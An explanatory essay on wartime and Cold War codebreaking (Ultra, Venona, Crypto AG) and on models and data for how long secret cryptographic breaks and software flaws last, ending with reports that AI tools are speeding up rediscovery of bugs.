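In February 1943 both sides used codebreaking in the battle over a westbound convoy, ON.166. On the 18th the B-Dienst reported the convoy's position, and Dönitz's headquarters ordered a long line of U-boats across its path. Bletchley read the order on the 19th, and the Allies sent the convoy further south. That same day the B-Dienst read a new position that revealed the change of course, so the Germans added four U-boats at the southern end of the line. Bletchley read that order too, on the 20th, but a U-boat found the convoy before the next diversion could take effect. Over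 six days the U-boats sank 15 ships and lost two of their own.

Any estimate of Ultra's effect therefore depends on what is assumed about the B-Dienst. If the Allies had lost Ultra while the B-Dienst kept reading their messages, the U-boats would have known where the convoys were going without the Allies knowing where the U-boats were, which is roughly what happened in the second half of 1942. Some of the losses that historians attribute to the blackout were due to the B-Dienst, which was having great success against British naval ciphers then. If neither side had been able to read the other's messages, the Allies would have been worse off than they were, but by less than those losses suggest.

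In early 1943, by contrast, the B-Dienst was at its most successful. Some of Bletchley's work only made up for what the Germans were learning from British ciphers, so Ultra's net advantage was smaller than the number of ships it saved would suggest. The Allies did not secure the convoy cipher until a week after Dönitz had admitted defeat, so securing it can't explain his withdrawal in May.

### Keegan's argument and the case of Crete

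John Keegan went further than Gardner and argued that intelligence is secondary in war generally. In his view, force decides the outcome, and knowledge at most helps a commander fight on better terms. Keegan (2007) applied this to the U-boats in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, citing the historian Clay Blair's count that they sank 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys, or about 0.6 per cent. Keegan gave most of the credit to merchant crews who held their course and escorts who fought back, and concluded that the Allies could have won without the codebreakers.

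Many of the ships in Blair's count arrived safely with Ultra's help, so the count does not show that Ultra was unimportant. Oehlen puts the risk for a ship in convoy at 0.62 per cent when the Allies could read the U-boats' messages and 0.95 per cent when they could not. Both risks are small, but they exclude ships that sailed alone, which made up about half the losses. Keegan and Hinsley agree more than they seem to. Keegan asked whether the Allies would have won the Atlantic without Ultra. Hinsley also expected them to win, but was asking how long it would have taken.

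Grimsley (2015) also thinks that U-boats could never have forced Britain out of the war. Britain needed to import between 9.8 and 11.5 million tons of supplies a year, and the U-boats never came close to sinking that much. This comparison understates the danger, because each sunken ship would have carried many more cargoes. Grimsley still thinks that the Allies would have suffered terribly without the decrypts. He quotes the military historians Allan Millett and Williamson Murray, who call the Atlantic the only case in which intelligence alone decisively affected operations.

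Crete is Keegan's best example. General Freyberg had the German plan before the attack in May 1941 and still lost the island. Keegan's explanation, quoted in Carr's review of his book, was the "almost mindless courage" of German soldiers who would rather die than be beaten. Hinsley thought instead that the warning, although it could not save Crete, made German losses so heavy that the victory was hardly worth having.

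How strongly Crete supports Keegan's argument depends on whether Freyberg was free to act on the warning. If Cairo forbade it, as his son claimed, the battle shows that protecting a secret can stop a commander from using it, and is weak evidence about the value of knowing the enemy's plan. But the orders Freyberg issued make a complete ban unlikely, and his lack of aircraft supports Keegan's view that knowledge can't replace missing forces. Crete doesn't show that knowledge is useless to a commander who has those forces.

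A review published by the Hoover Institution found that Keegan's own examples often contradicted his argument. In the American Civil War, Stonewall Jackson held off a much larger army while he knew the ground better, and lost when that advantage ended. The reviewer also objected to Keegan's method, since no single cause, whether codebreaking, courage or tanks, will look decisive if a historian divides a battle into enough of them. Warner added that Keegan had considered only what generals and admirals learn about the enemy in front of them, and had left out the intelligence that national leaders use to make policy.

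The reviewer's objection to the method is the stronger of the two, especially since Keegan conceded that intelligence "may be usually necessary". Intelligence was decisive if an army would have lost without it, even if the army's guns were decisive too. Keegan showed only that intelligence rarely wins a battle by itself.

### Where Ultra was decisive

Ultra can fairly be called decisive in the Atlantic in the second half of 1941, when the Allies had few other ways to protect convoys, although the number of ships it saved is uncertain. In 1943 it was one of several things the Allies probably needed to win the Battle of the Atlantic as early as May.

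*The Other Ultra* (O'Hara and Cernuschi, 2013) reports that, since 1974, Ultra has been widely accepted as decisive against Mediterranean shipping to North Africa. Bletchley read the Italian cipher for supply convoys from the summer of 1941, and by July 1942 it was producing 4,000 decrypts a month from it. In the second half of August the British sank a third of the cargo on its way to Rommel and 41 per cent of the fuel, and he gave up his last attack towards Cairo after two days. In October they sank 45 per cent of the cargo.

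Hinsley's strongest claim is that Ultra alone kept Rommel out of Egypt that summer. He points out that Rommel's army had asked for maps of Egyptian cities and that Hitler was sending more troops. This proves that the Germans expected to get there, but not that they could have. The Germans had also been reading the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo until June, so the British improvement in July came partly from the Germans losing that source. Ultra was very likely decisive in stopping Rommel in July, but not at El Alamein, where the British had far more tanks and aircraft. During the later fighting in Tunisia, the British often learned as much from air reconnaissance and other sources as from Ultra.

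Ultra was seldom decisive in Italy. The exception was Anzio in February 1944. Hinsley thought the Allies held the beachhead there only because they knew from decrypts when, where and in what strength the Germans would counter-attack.

The evidence for Normandy is good but harder to judge. Before the landings the Allies had identified and located 58 German divisions in the west, with only two mistakes that mattered. They did not know exactly where the 21st Panzer Division was near Caen, and they failed to take the city in the first two days. They also did not expect to find the 352nd Infantry Division on the coast, where it delayed the advance from Omaha and Gold beaches. If two mistakes did that much harm, an invasion planned without Ultra could easily have gone wrong. In May decrypts had also revealed German reinforcements arriving near Cherbourg, in time for the Allies to change their plans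 for Utah beach. On 10 June decrypts revealed the location of the German armoured force's headquarters, and bombers destroyed it the same day.

Hinsley believed that without this knowledge the invasion would have been impracticable or failed. He may be right, but the Allies also controlled the sea and the air, and there was no comparable landing without Ultra to compare it with. In the last nine months of the war, the Allies had more decrypts than ever but used them worse. Hinsley thought they might have avoided the defeat at Arnhem and the surprise of the German offensive in the Ardennes if they had paid more attention to the decrypts.

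The case that codebreaking was decisive is as strong for Midway, in the Pacific, as for any of these battles. It is weakest for the Eastern Front, where Germany suffered most of its military losses. As far as Hinsley knew, the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives without any help from Ultra.

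## What did Venona gain from old intercepted messages?

Ultra and Magic helped commanders most when decrypts reached them within hours or days. Venona, the American project that read some of the Soviet Union's wartime telegrams, was much slower. Its codebreakers first read whole sentences of a Soviet intelligence telegram in December 1946, more than two and a half years after it was sent from New York to Moscow, and they were still working on telegrams from the 1940s in 1980. By then the Soviet Union had known about the project for decades and had changed its ciphers, but the new ciphers didn't protect the messages the Americans already had.

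### The duplicated pads

Moscow had used one-time pads for its most secret messages since Baldwin's speech in 1927. Its clerks turned each telegram into code groups with a code book, then added numbers from a pad, called additives. Around 1942, apparently under wartime pressure, the Soviet centre that made the pads printed some pages twice. The copies went to different users, so a trade official and an intelligence officer could use the same additives even if both followed the rules.

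The US Army knew nothing of this when it started work on the telegrams on 1 February 1943 at Arlington Hall, its codebreaking centre in Virginia. According to Benson (1995), who wrote a top-secret history of the project for NSA, the army gave the job to two newcomers. Gene Grabeel had been a schoolteacher only weeks earlier, and Leonard Zubko was an infantry lieutenant who knew Russian. They had several filing cabinets of telegrams, most of them about trade. Since 1939 the army had intercepted some by radio and secretly photographed others at American cable companies. Once the United States was at war, the companies had to give the censors a copy of every international telegram.

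That October Lieutenant Richard Hallock, a peacetime scholar of cuneiform, used punched-card machines to compare the beginnings and ends of 10,000 trade telegrams. He found pairs that clearly shared additives. The team later found several thousand reused pages, but none that clerks had used more than twice. This was discouraging, because most codebreakers then thought they needed at least three messages on the same page.

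Two messages enciphered with the same page of additives were enough if the codebreakers could guess part of one of them. The Soviets sent long trade messages in several parts, and each part after the first began with the number of the previous telegram. That number also appeared unenciphered on the outside of the previous telegram, so the codebreakers could be almost certain of the first four code groups in the next part. As with JN-25, this gave them additives that they could remove from the other message on the same page.

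A Soviet change made those other messages easier to find. From 1 May 1944 the KGB (the Soviet secret service's later name) began each telegram with the first five-digit group on the pad page, undisguised, to show the receiver which page to use. In November Genevieve Feinstein, who as Genevieve Grotjan had found the pattern in Purple, suggested comparing these groups with the additives from the trade messages. If a KGB telegram began with 37284, for example, and that group appeared in the right place among the trade additives, the two clerks had probably used copies of the same page. Within days the team had found several hundred such pages, though it didn't yet know whose telegrams these were.

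### Gardner and the code book

Removing the additives left the team with code groups it could not understand. By the summer of 1946 it had recovered about 2,000 of them but knew the meaning of only about 20. Meredith Gardner, a language teacher before the war, then began reconstructing the code book. According to NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*, he made his first progress with English text. KGB officers in New York often quoted English documents, and their clerks spelled out the words using a special part of the code book.

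Gardner worked out that part on 13 December 1946 and read a forecast that Roosevelt would probably win the most votes in 1944 but lose the election. A week later he read a list of scientists working on the atomic bomb, including Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi. In the spring of 1947 he read parts of two telegrams that quoted secret War Department papers, and army intelligence found the originals. The codebreakers eventually worked out more than 8,400 of the book's 10,000 groups without seeing a copy.

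Most translations had gaps. Some passages contained code groups too rare to work out. Others were encrypted with pad pages that had no duplicate, so codebreaking can never recover them.

These gaps could mislead the codebreakers. In April 1948 Gardner had part of a New York telegram describing a 25-year-old Communist who had taken a course at Cooper Union, a New York college, lost a job at an army laboratory and gone to work for Western Electric. The first 24 code groups were missing, and he thought the telegram described ANTENNA, a Soviet agent later identified as Julius Rosenberg. When the codebreakers recovered the missing groups in 1950, they learned that ANTENNA had been describing a friend, Alfred Sarant, whom he then recruited. The FBI may have spent part of those two years looking for the wrong man.

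### How much they read

The Americans, with British help from 1948, translated about 3,000 messages at least in part. Benson counted 700,000 messages in the project's archive, most of them on trade or consular business, so they translated fewer than one in 200. How much they could read depended heavily on the year and the sender, as the figures in NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) show:

| Messages to Moscow | Share read |
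|---|---|
| KGB New York, 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB New York, 1943 | 15% |
| KGB New York, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB Washington, 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, Washington, 1943 | about 50% |

The main reason is that few of the 1942 messages used duplicated pages, while many of the 1944 ones did. Until late 1943, the KGB had also used an older and harder code book, which the Americans broke only in 1953 and 1954. They then realised they had owned part of it since 1945. The Finns had captured a half-burned copy from a Soviet consulate in 1941, and an American team had later found a photocopy in a German castle.

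### From cover names to people

A telegram might give an agent's cover name and a few facts about his work, travels or family, which the FBI compared with its files. From October 1948, Robert Lamphere of the FBI worked directly with Gardner. *Venona* (Hatch, 2022) quotes Lamphere comparing himself to someone standing inside the enemy's house with a set of keys and no idea where the corridors led.

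Telegrams from 1944 about an agent code-named REST, later CHARLES, led investigators to Klaus Fuchs in the summer of 1949. Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. He confessed in January 1950, and his confession helped the FBI find his American courier, Harry Gold. Gold led them to David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos and Julius Rosenberg's brother-in-law.

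The decrypts pointed to Rosenberg too. Gardner had known since 1947 that ANTENNA, whom the KGB later renamed LIBERAL, had a 29-year-old wife called Ethel. Her name had given him some trouble because the clerk had encoded it in three pieces, E, THE and L. The FBI did not match the cover name to Rosenberg until June 1950. Gardner remembered army intelligence suggesting Rosenberg before October 1948, but Lamphere did not believe it had.

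Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington, had the cover name HOMER. The Americans read only 36 of the KGB's Washington telegrams from 1945, but six contained his material. Gardner began reading HOMER telegrams in 1947 or 1948, but took some time to realise they were all about the same person, because the KGB also called him "G." and misspelled his cover name. The British did not conclude that HOMER was Maclean until 1951.

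Many cover names remain unidentified. Most of those in the New York traffic appear in three messages or fewer, so investigators have very little to check.

### Why the decrypts stayed out of court

Prosecutors never used the decrypts at a trial. They would have had to explain in public how the government got them, and probably put a codebreaker on the witness stand. The defence could have attacked the gaps in the text and the FBI's reasons for matching a cover name to a person. The FBI therefore needed a confession or a witness. One such witness, Greenglass, testified against the Rosenbergs, who were executed in 1953.

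Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, was never charged. The evidence against him was unusually strong because one telegram, sent before the KGB began calling him MLAD, gave his real name. But he admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the FBI had no witness. Hall later moved to England, where he worked as a biologist at Cambridge.

This secrecy also affected reputations. Elizabeth Bentley, a former KGB courier, had named dozens of Soviet agents to the FBI in 1945, but she had no documents and many people did not believe her. According to the NSA, the decrypts confirmed most of what she said, but the government could not say so publicly.

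### Weisband, Philby and the changes of 1948

Bentley also told the FBI that the KGB had heard of the American work in the spring of 1944. She said that Lauchlin Currie, an aide to Roosevelt, had warned a friend that the United States was about to break the Soviet code. Currie denied it. If the KGB made its change of 1 May 1944 in response to this warning, it backfired, because the change gave Feinstein a way to find the duplicated pages. Benson thinks the change may well have had other causes.

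William Weisband was a much better source. He was a Russian speaker who had been a Soviet agent before he joined the army. He worked in Arlington Hall's Russian section from 1945 and could see most of what it was doing. Besides working on Venona, the section was reading current Soviet military messages. In 1948 the Soviet Union changed its high-level ciphers and moved much of its traffic from radio to landlines, and the Americans lost access to these messages.

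An official inquiry concluded that Soviet security staff had noticed the weaknesses themselves. Frank Rowlett, who had helped break Purple and was now a senior official at Arlington Hall, thought a spy was the more likely explanation. Weisband never confessed, so nobody has proved that he caused the changes, but he had the access and the contacts to do it.

Venona helped the FBI catch Weisband. In 1949 the FBI identified Amadeo Sabatini as the man behind a cover name in the telegrams. Sabatini said he had handled an agent at an aircraft company in California. In April 1950 that agent, Jones Orin York, told the FBI about an earlier handler, who had introduced himself with half of a torn photograph of Shirley Temple. York identified this handler as Weisband from a picture. Weisband went to prison for a year for contempt of court but was never charged with espionage.

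Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent, was in Washington from 1949 to 1951 and regularly received summaries of the translations. He knew that investigators were close to identifying HOMER, and in May 1951 Maclean fled to the Soviet Union with Guy Burgess, another agent. Moscow couldn't get its old telegrams back, so it could only wait or withdraw spies before the decrypts exposed them.

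### Why the old messages stayed readable

The Soviet Union could issue new code books and pads in 1948, but the Americans already had both telegrams from each duplicated pair on file. American and British investigators identified Fuchs, Rosenberg and Maclean after the cipher changes, and Gardner's successors produced 39 new translations between 1978 and 1980. If the Germans had made a similar discovery in 1942, the Allies would have lost most of Ultra within weeks, because Ultra depended on reading new messages as well as old ones. Like Venona, the modern strategy of "harvest now, decrypt later" relies on storing encrypted messages until someone can break them.

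Most old messages, however, are not worth reading. The Americans rarely translated the trade telegrams, which had been essential for breaking the system, because lists of wartime spare parts were no longer useful in 1948. The KGB telegrams stayed useful longer because a spy recruited in 1944 could still have access to secrets in 1950. NSA ended the project in 1980 partly because investigators could no longer follow up leads that were more than thirty years old.

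Venona also depended on someone having kept the messages. John Tiltman recalled that during the war the British had a room full of Soviet telegrams that they could not read, so they "just threw the lot away" and later regretted it. Benson could not establish exactly when this happened. The codebreakers had only a small set of the KGB London office's messages, mostly from September 1945, and these contained Philby's cover name, STANLEY.

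### How many spies?

In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) count 349 people in the United States who had "a covert relationship" with Soviet intelligence. They conclude that the Soviets had spies in almost every important American military and diplomatic agency. Critics such as the journalist Victor Navasky object that such a list makes everyone on it look like a spy, including people who may only have talked to a Soviet officer without knowing who he was.

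The critics are right that appearing in the telegrams does not prove that someone worked for the Soviets, and Benson's history begins with the same warning. Roosevelt, for example, had a cover name, KAPITAN. In the best-known disputed case, NSA's analysts relied on one telegram to identify ALES as "probably" Alger Hiss, a State Department official. But the telegrams also quote secret papers that army intelligence later found in its own files, and they match much of what Bentley had said before anyone decrypted them. The evidence for a large Soviet spy network is therefore very strong, even though the evidence against someone who appears in only one or two messages can be weak.

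### The release, and whether Truman knew

The public could not judge any of this until July 1995, when the director of the CIA released translations of 49 messages, nearly all about atomic espionage (Benson and Warner, *Venona*, 1996). The rest followed over the next few years. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired a government commission on secrecy, thought the government had kept the secret far too long. The Soviets had known about Venona since the 1940s, so the secrecy had mainly kept Americans from knowing about it.

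Moynihan believed they included President Truman, who dismissed the accusations by Bentley and others as a "red herring" in 1948. His main evidence was an FBI memo from October 1949, described in the CIA's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000). Admiral Earl Stone, who ran the codebreaking agency, had wanted to tell the president and the head of the CIA. General Carter Clarke objected, and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sided with Clarke. Bradley said he would tell the president himself if the contents required it. The Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* quotes a passage in which Moynihan found it troubling that Truman had learned about Communist espionage only from public sources such as hearings.

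In October 1950 the FBI sent President Truman's intelligence adviser, Admiral Sidney Souers, a "carefully paraphrased" report that Harry Dexter White, a former Treasury official, had been a Soviet agent. The report drew on a Venona decrypt but probably did not explain the codebreaking. Michael Warner, a CIA historian, found no sign in Truman's papers that the report had reached him. Warner thought Souers had probably not mentioned it because Truman was dealing with the Korean War and an attempt on his life. Truman may therefore have received a conclusion from Venona without knowing its source, but more likely he received nothing. The CIA got its first official briefing on Venona in 1953, four years after the Soviet agent Kim Philby began receiving the summaries.

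## How long does a secret break last, and when should its holder use it?

The Venona codebreakers had decades to work on old telegrams, but a state that reads a rival's current messages can lose that ability at any time. If it acts on what it reads, the rival may work out how it knew, but if it holds back, someone else may find and publish the same weakness before the state has gained anything. Nimitz faced this choice when he approved the attack on Yamamoto.

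### The timing of surprise

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod treated broken codes, spies, double agents and new weapons as the same kind of resource, because each can surprise an enemy but may stop working once the enemy has seen it used.

He illustrated the choice with a dice game. The values he gave fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50 on average and the player can cash in one roll for three times the number shown, in dollars. A player who takes the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better raises this to $8.25. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because it takes an average of six rolls, costing $21, to win $18.

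Axelrod warned that a state may be most confident of predicting its rival's behaviour just when a surprise is most likely, because a rival that holds such a resource will save it for an important occasion. He also noted that waiting makes less sense in peacetime if the risk of losing the resource is the same every year. Important events in peacetime are so far apart that the resource may be gone before the next one, so the holder has a reason to use it for smaller gains, such as influencing the rival's defence spending.

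### A model with numbers

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned the idea into a model of when to use a secret way into a rival's computers. It works equally well for a secret break in a cipher. The model needs eight quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | Stakes: what the holder would gain by using the break this year |
| T | Threshold: the lowest stakes at which the holder will use it |
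| p | The chance that this year's stakes reach T |
| G | The average stakes in the years when they do |
| w | Discount: what a gain of 1 next year is worth today |
| P | Persistence: the chance that an unused break still works next year |
| S | Stealth: the chance that a break still works next year after use |
| V | The value of the break to its holder |

The holder knows this year's stakes but not next year's, only how likely each level is. If the stakes reach the threshold, the holder uses the break and gains G on average, and has a chance S of still having it next year. A working break next year is worth wV today, so this outcome is worth G + wSV. If the stakes fall short, the holder waits, which is worth wPV. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives

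V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

and collecting the terms in V gives

V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S))

Suppose that the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 each year, that w is 0.9, and that a break has an even chance of surviving use, so S is 0.5. If P is 0.9 and the holder waits for a 3, the stakes are high enough in four years out of six and average 4.5 in those years. The top of the formula is then 3 and the bottom is 0.43, so the break is worth 6.98. The other values are as follows:

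| Threshold | P = 0.98 | P = 0.9 | P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.36 | 6.36 | **6.36** |
| 2 | 6.97 | 6.80 | 6.06 |
| 3 | 7.39 | **6.98** | 5.45 |
| 4 | **7.49** | 6.76 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 7.00 | 5.91 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 5.26 | 4.00 | 1.82 |

The holder should wait for stakes of at least 4 if the persistence is 0.98, and at least 3 if it is 0.9. At 0.5, the holder should use the break immediately, whatever the stakes. Using the break lowers its chance of survival from P to S, which reduces future gains by w(P − S)V. That loss is about 3.2 at a persistence of 0.98, about 2.5 at 0.9, and zero at 0.5, where an unused break is as likely to fail as a used one. Waiting is therefore not worthwhile when others may soon find the weakness.

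Waiting doesn't gain much in this example. Even with a persistence of 0.98, the best policy is worth only 18 per cent more than using the break every year. But in international politics a few events matter far more than the rest. If the stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder should wait for a stake of at least 16, and doing so is worth 60 per cent more than using the break every year.

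Stealth has the opposite effect on the threshold. Axelrod and Iliev calculated that, with a persistence of 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 nearly triples the value of the resource and lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. The reconnaissance flights that disguised Ultra raised the chance that the source would survive, so commanders could use it for ordinary convoys as well as great battles. Reading intercepted messages does not by itself reveal the break, so its holder should start reading at once and apply the threshold only to acting on them.

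Axelrod and Iliev tested the model on real cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges, depended on four flaws unknown to the software's makers. If each flaw had a 90 per cent chance of remaining usable for a year, the chance that all four would was about 66 per cent. Stuxnet's designers also hid it well enough to escape detection for 17 months. Low persistence and good stealth both favour early use, and the attackers did use it early.

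Their example of bad timing is China's decision in 2010 to stop exporting rare earths, which electronics makers need. China controlled 97 per cent of the world's exports and stopped them during a quarrel with Japan over the captain of a fishing boat. Japan released the captain within three days, but then Japan, the United States and others invested in production outside China. China could probably have kept this power for years if it had not used it in a fairly minor dispute.

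The model is better at showing which factors matter than at producing numbers a real government could use. Paulson and Griffin built an alternative in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, partly because so many of the original's quantities are hard to measure. When applied to codebreaking, the original also omits stored messages, which a break can still open after the rival has changed its ciphers. Persistence is the hardest quantity to estimate, because a rival who finds the same weakness has good reason to keep the discovery secret.

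### How long mathematical secrets have lasted

The best evidence on how long mathematical secrets last comes from discoveries that governments made first and outsiders later repeated. The clearest example is what is now called public-key encryption, which is a way of protecting messages rather than breaking them. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor, argued in a secret paper that it was possible, but he had no mathematical method for it. Clifford Cocks, a recent recruit, found one in 1973, and his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

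Outsiders took two to six years to catch up. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published both Ellis's idea and Williamson's method. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, announced Cocks's method in 1977 and published it in full in 1978. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, independently thought of public-key encryption in 1974. GCHQ said nothing publicly until 1997, by which time the public versions were protecting much of the internet.

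Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer, about sixteen years. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Differences in the output that turn up more often than they should reveal information about the key. By 1974, the NSA and the IBM designers working on the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard (DES) both knew the technique. The designers made DES resistant to it, and IBM kept quiet at the NSA's request because the technique worked on many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. They used it to break FEAL, a Japanese cipher whose designers had published it in 1987 without knowing of the danger. Outsiders could study DES throughout those years and suspected that the NSA was hiding something in its design, but they did not work out what.

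These four lead times, of two, four, six and sixteen years, average seven years. If the chance of rediscovery were the same every year, it would be about 14 per cent, giving a persistence of about 0.86. This estimate is only slightly better than a guess, since three of the four lead times come from the same line of work. The list also leaves out any secret that outsiders have still not found, which makes the average too short. But very few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s, so a similar secret would probably not last as long today.

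The spyware Flame shows what can happen once outsiders are working on the same problem. Security researchers announced in May 2012 that they had found it, mostly on machines in the Middle East. It spread by posing as a Windows update, which required a valid Microsoft signature. Signing software reduces a file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and signs only the hash. Flame's makers constructed two certificates with the same hash, known as a collision, so that Microsoft's signature on a harmless one was also valid for the one they wanted.

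Academic researchers had published such an attack in 2007, on the same ageing hash method, MD5. But Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, examined the certificate and found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant. The certificate dated from February 2010, so the forgery had gone unnoticed for more than two years. Microsoft blocked it within a week of the announcement.

A break can also last because its victims underestimate a rival's resources. In 2015 a group of academic cryptographers described an attack they called Logjam on Diffie and Hellman's method. Each connection uses a large prime number, and many servers used the same few primes. Most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that work once in advance and then quickly break each connection that uses the prime. For the 512-bit primes that some servers still accepted, the preparation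 took the researchers a week, and breaking each connection then took about a minute.

They estimated that a state could do the same for a 1024-bit prime with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computers. Breaking one such prime would let it read connections to about two-thirds of the virtual private network (VPN) servers they examined, which organisations use to protect their traffic. Leaked documents showed that the NSA was decrypting VPN traffic on a large scale, which the researchers thought was consistent with such a break. That is plausible, but the documents do not show how the agency did it. The mathematics had been public since the 1990s, so the only secret would have been that someone had paid for the computing.

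### Crypto AG

The longest-lasting advantage known from the post-war period came from owning a cipher machine manufacturer, not from a mathematical discovery. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it and had it sell many of its customers machines with weakened ciphers, which American and German codebreakers could read. The Germans left in 1993 and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in 2020, using an internal CIA history.

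The Crypto AG operation lasted nearly half a century despite several scares. In 1977 the company fired an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after he had apparently fixed the weakness in Syria's machines on his own initiative. When Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War of 1982, a company adviser blamed an old voice scrambler, and the Argentines kept buying. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, much as Baldwin had quoted Soviet telegrams in 1927. Iran noticed, and in 1992 it arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, who knew nothing about the rigging, and held him for nine months. Several countries then suspended or cancelled their contracts. According to the CIA history, Iran began buying again almost immediately.

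The owners could protect this advantage in ways that the discoverer of a mathematical weakness can't. They chose who received weakened machines, reassured worried customers, dismissed troublesome staff, and put a new weakness into each new model. Their own governments could also use other equipment. A state that finds a mathematical weakness often relies on the same cipher itself, and it can't stop foreign mathematicians from studying that cipher. But the rigging gave no access to Soviet or Chinese ciphers, because neither country bought the company's machines.

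### What software flaws suggest

Too few secret mathematical breaks are known to calculate a reliable rate of rediscovery. Researchers have much better data on zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker has not yet fixed and often doesn't know about. States collect them to break into computers. Zero-days are only a partial guide to ciphers, because programmers constantly rewrite software, while a cipher can stay the same for decades.

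In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. A private group of researchers had collected them between 2002 and 2016. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the flaws the group held. Exploits that the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps because someone else already knew about them.

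The average life and the yearly rate imply different levels of risk. At a constant risk, an average life of 6.9 years means losing about 13 or 14 per cent a year, more than twice 5.76 per cent. The lower figure is the median of rates that varied widely from year to year, and it counts only overlaps within a single year. Over the whole fourteen years the overlap was 40 per cent. A persistence between 0.86 and 0.94 is therefore a fair reading of the study.

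*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates. It examined more than 2,600 serious flaws in four widely used pieces of software and counted how often two different parties had reported the same one. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. The gap with the RAND study is widest over short periods. Within three months, other people had reported 9.5 per cent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 per cent of the Android ones, compared with less than 1 per cent in the RAND study.

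Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Ablon and Bogart compared one group's private collection with the flaws the public later found. The group had chosen flaws it could turn into working exploits, and may have searched in unusual ways. Herr and colleagues compared people who were reporting flaws to the same companies, often for rewards and with similar tools. Some of those flaws must have been easy to find. Figures they obtained from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, support this explanation, since bug hunters duplicated 16.9 per cent of the most severe flaws but 28.1 per cent of those in the next tier.

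The two studies also started counting at different points in a flaw's life. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only between the first report and the public fix, and more than 60 per cent of the Chrome and Android duplicates came within a month. New code or a new testing tool probably exposed many of these flaws to several people at once. A private collection also holds old flaws that everyone else has overlooked for years.

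The RAND figures are probably closer to what a state's codebreakers could expect, because the flaws were harder to find and their owners were keeping them secret. But both studies miss rediscoveries by criminals and foreign agencies that tell nobody. These put the first holder's own country in danger, though the holder can still use the flaw. Herr and colleagues mention five serious flaws that leaked from the NSA, one of which someone else had already found and used, but five cases are too few to show how often this happens.

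In the worked example, with stealth at 0.5, the best threshold depends on the yearly risk of losing an unused break. It is 4 if that risk is below about 4 per cent, 3 up to about 17 per cent, 2 up to about a third, and 1 beyond that. The RAND figures, the overall rate in *Taking Stock* and the average of the four mathematical lead times all give a threshold of 3, and the Android rate gives 2.

### Has AI made rediscovery faster?

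People who maintain widely used software say they are receiving more bug reports. Willy Tarreau helps maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day by early 2026, most of them correct. Every day, two people were also reporting the same bug, which he said "never happened before".

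Another kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, reported that different groups were submitting the same flaw within a few days of each other (greg k-h, 2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blamed the duplicates on "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (Linux Magazine, *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*). Daniel Stenberg, who runs the data-transfer program curl, gave the same reason for duplicates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The kernel's rules now treat a flaw found with AI as already public. Torvalds called such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*).

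Slower repairs, which would leave more time for a second report, do not seem to explain the increase in duplicates. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in this field, sampled 1,417 notices from a large disclosure programme and found that the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome fixed flaws found by AI faster than other flaws. However, more people are sending reports, which alone would produce some extra duplicates even if each person searched no better than before.

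Controlled tests show that different models find only some of the same flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Echo had three leading models search the same three projects. Of the 121 possible flaws they found, one appeared in all three models' results and another 20 appeared in two. This is less reassuring than the headline suggests for anyone hoping to keep a flaw secret, because 17 per cent of the flaws turned up in at least two models' results in a single round of testing, more than the 12.7 per cent overlap that *Taking Stock* recorded among human and automated reports.

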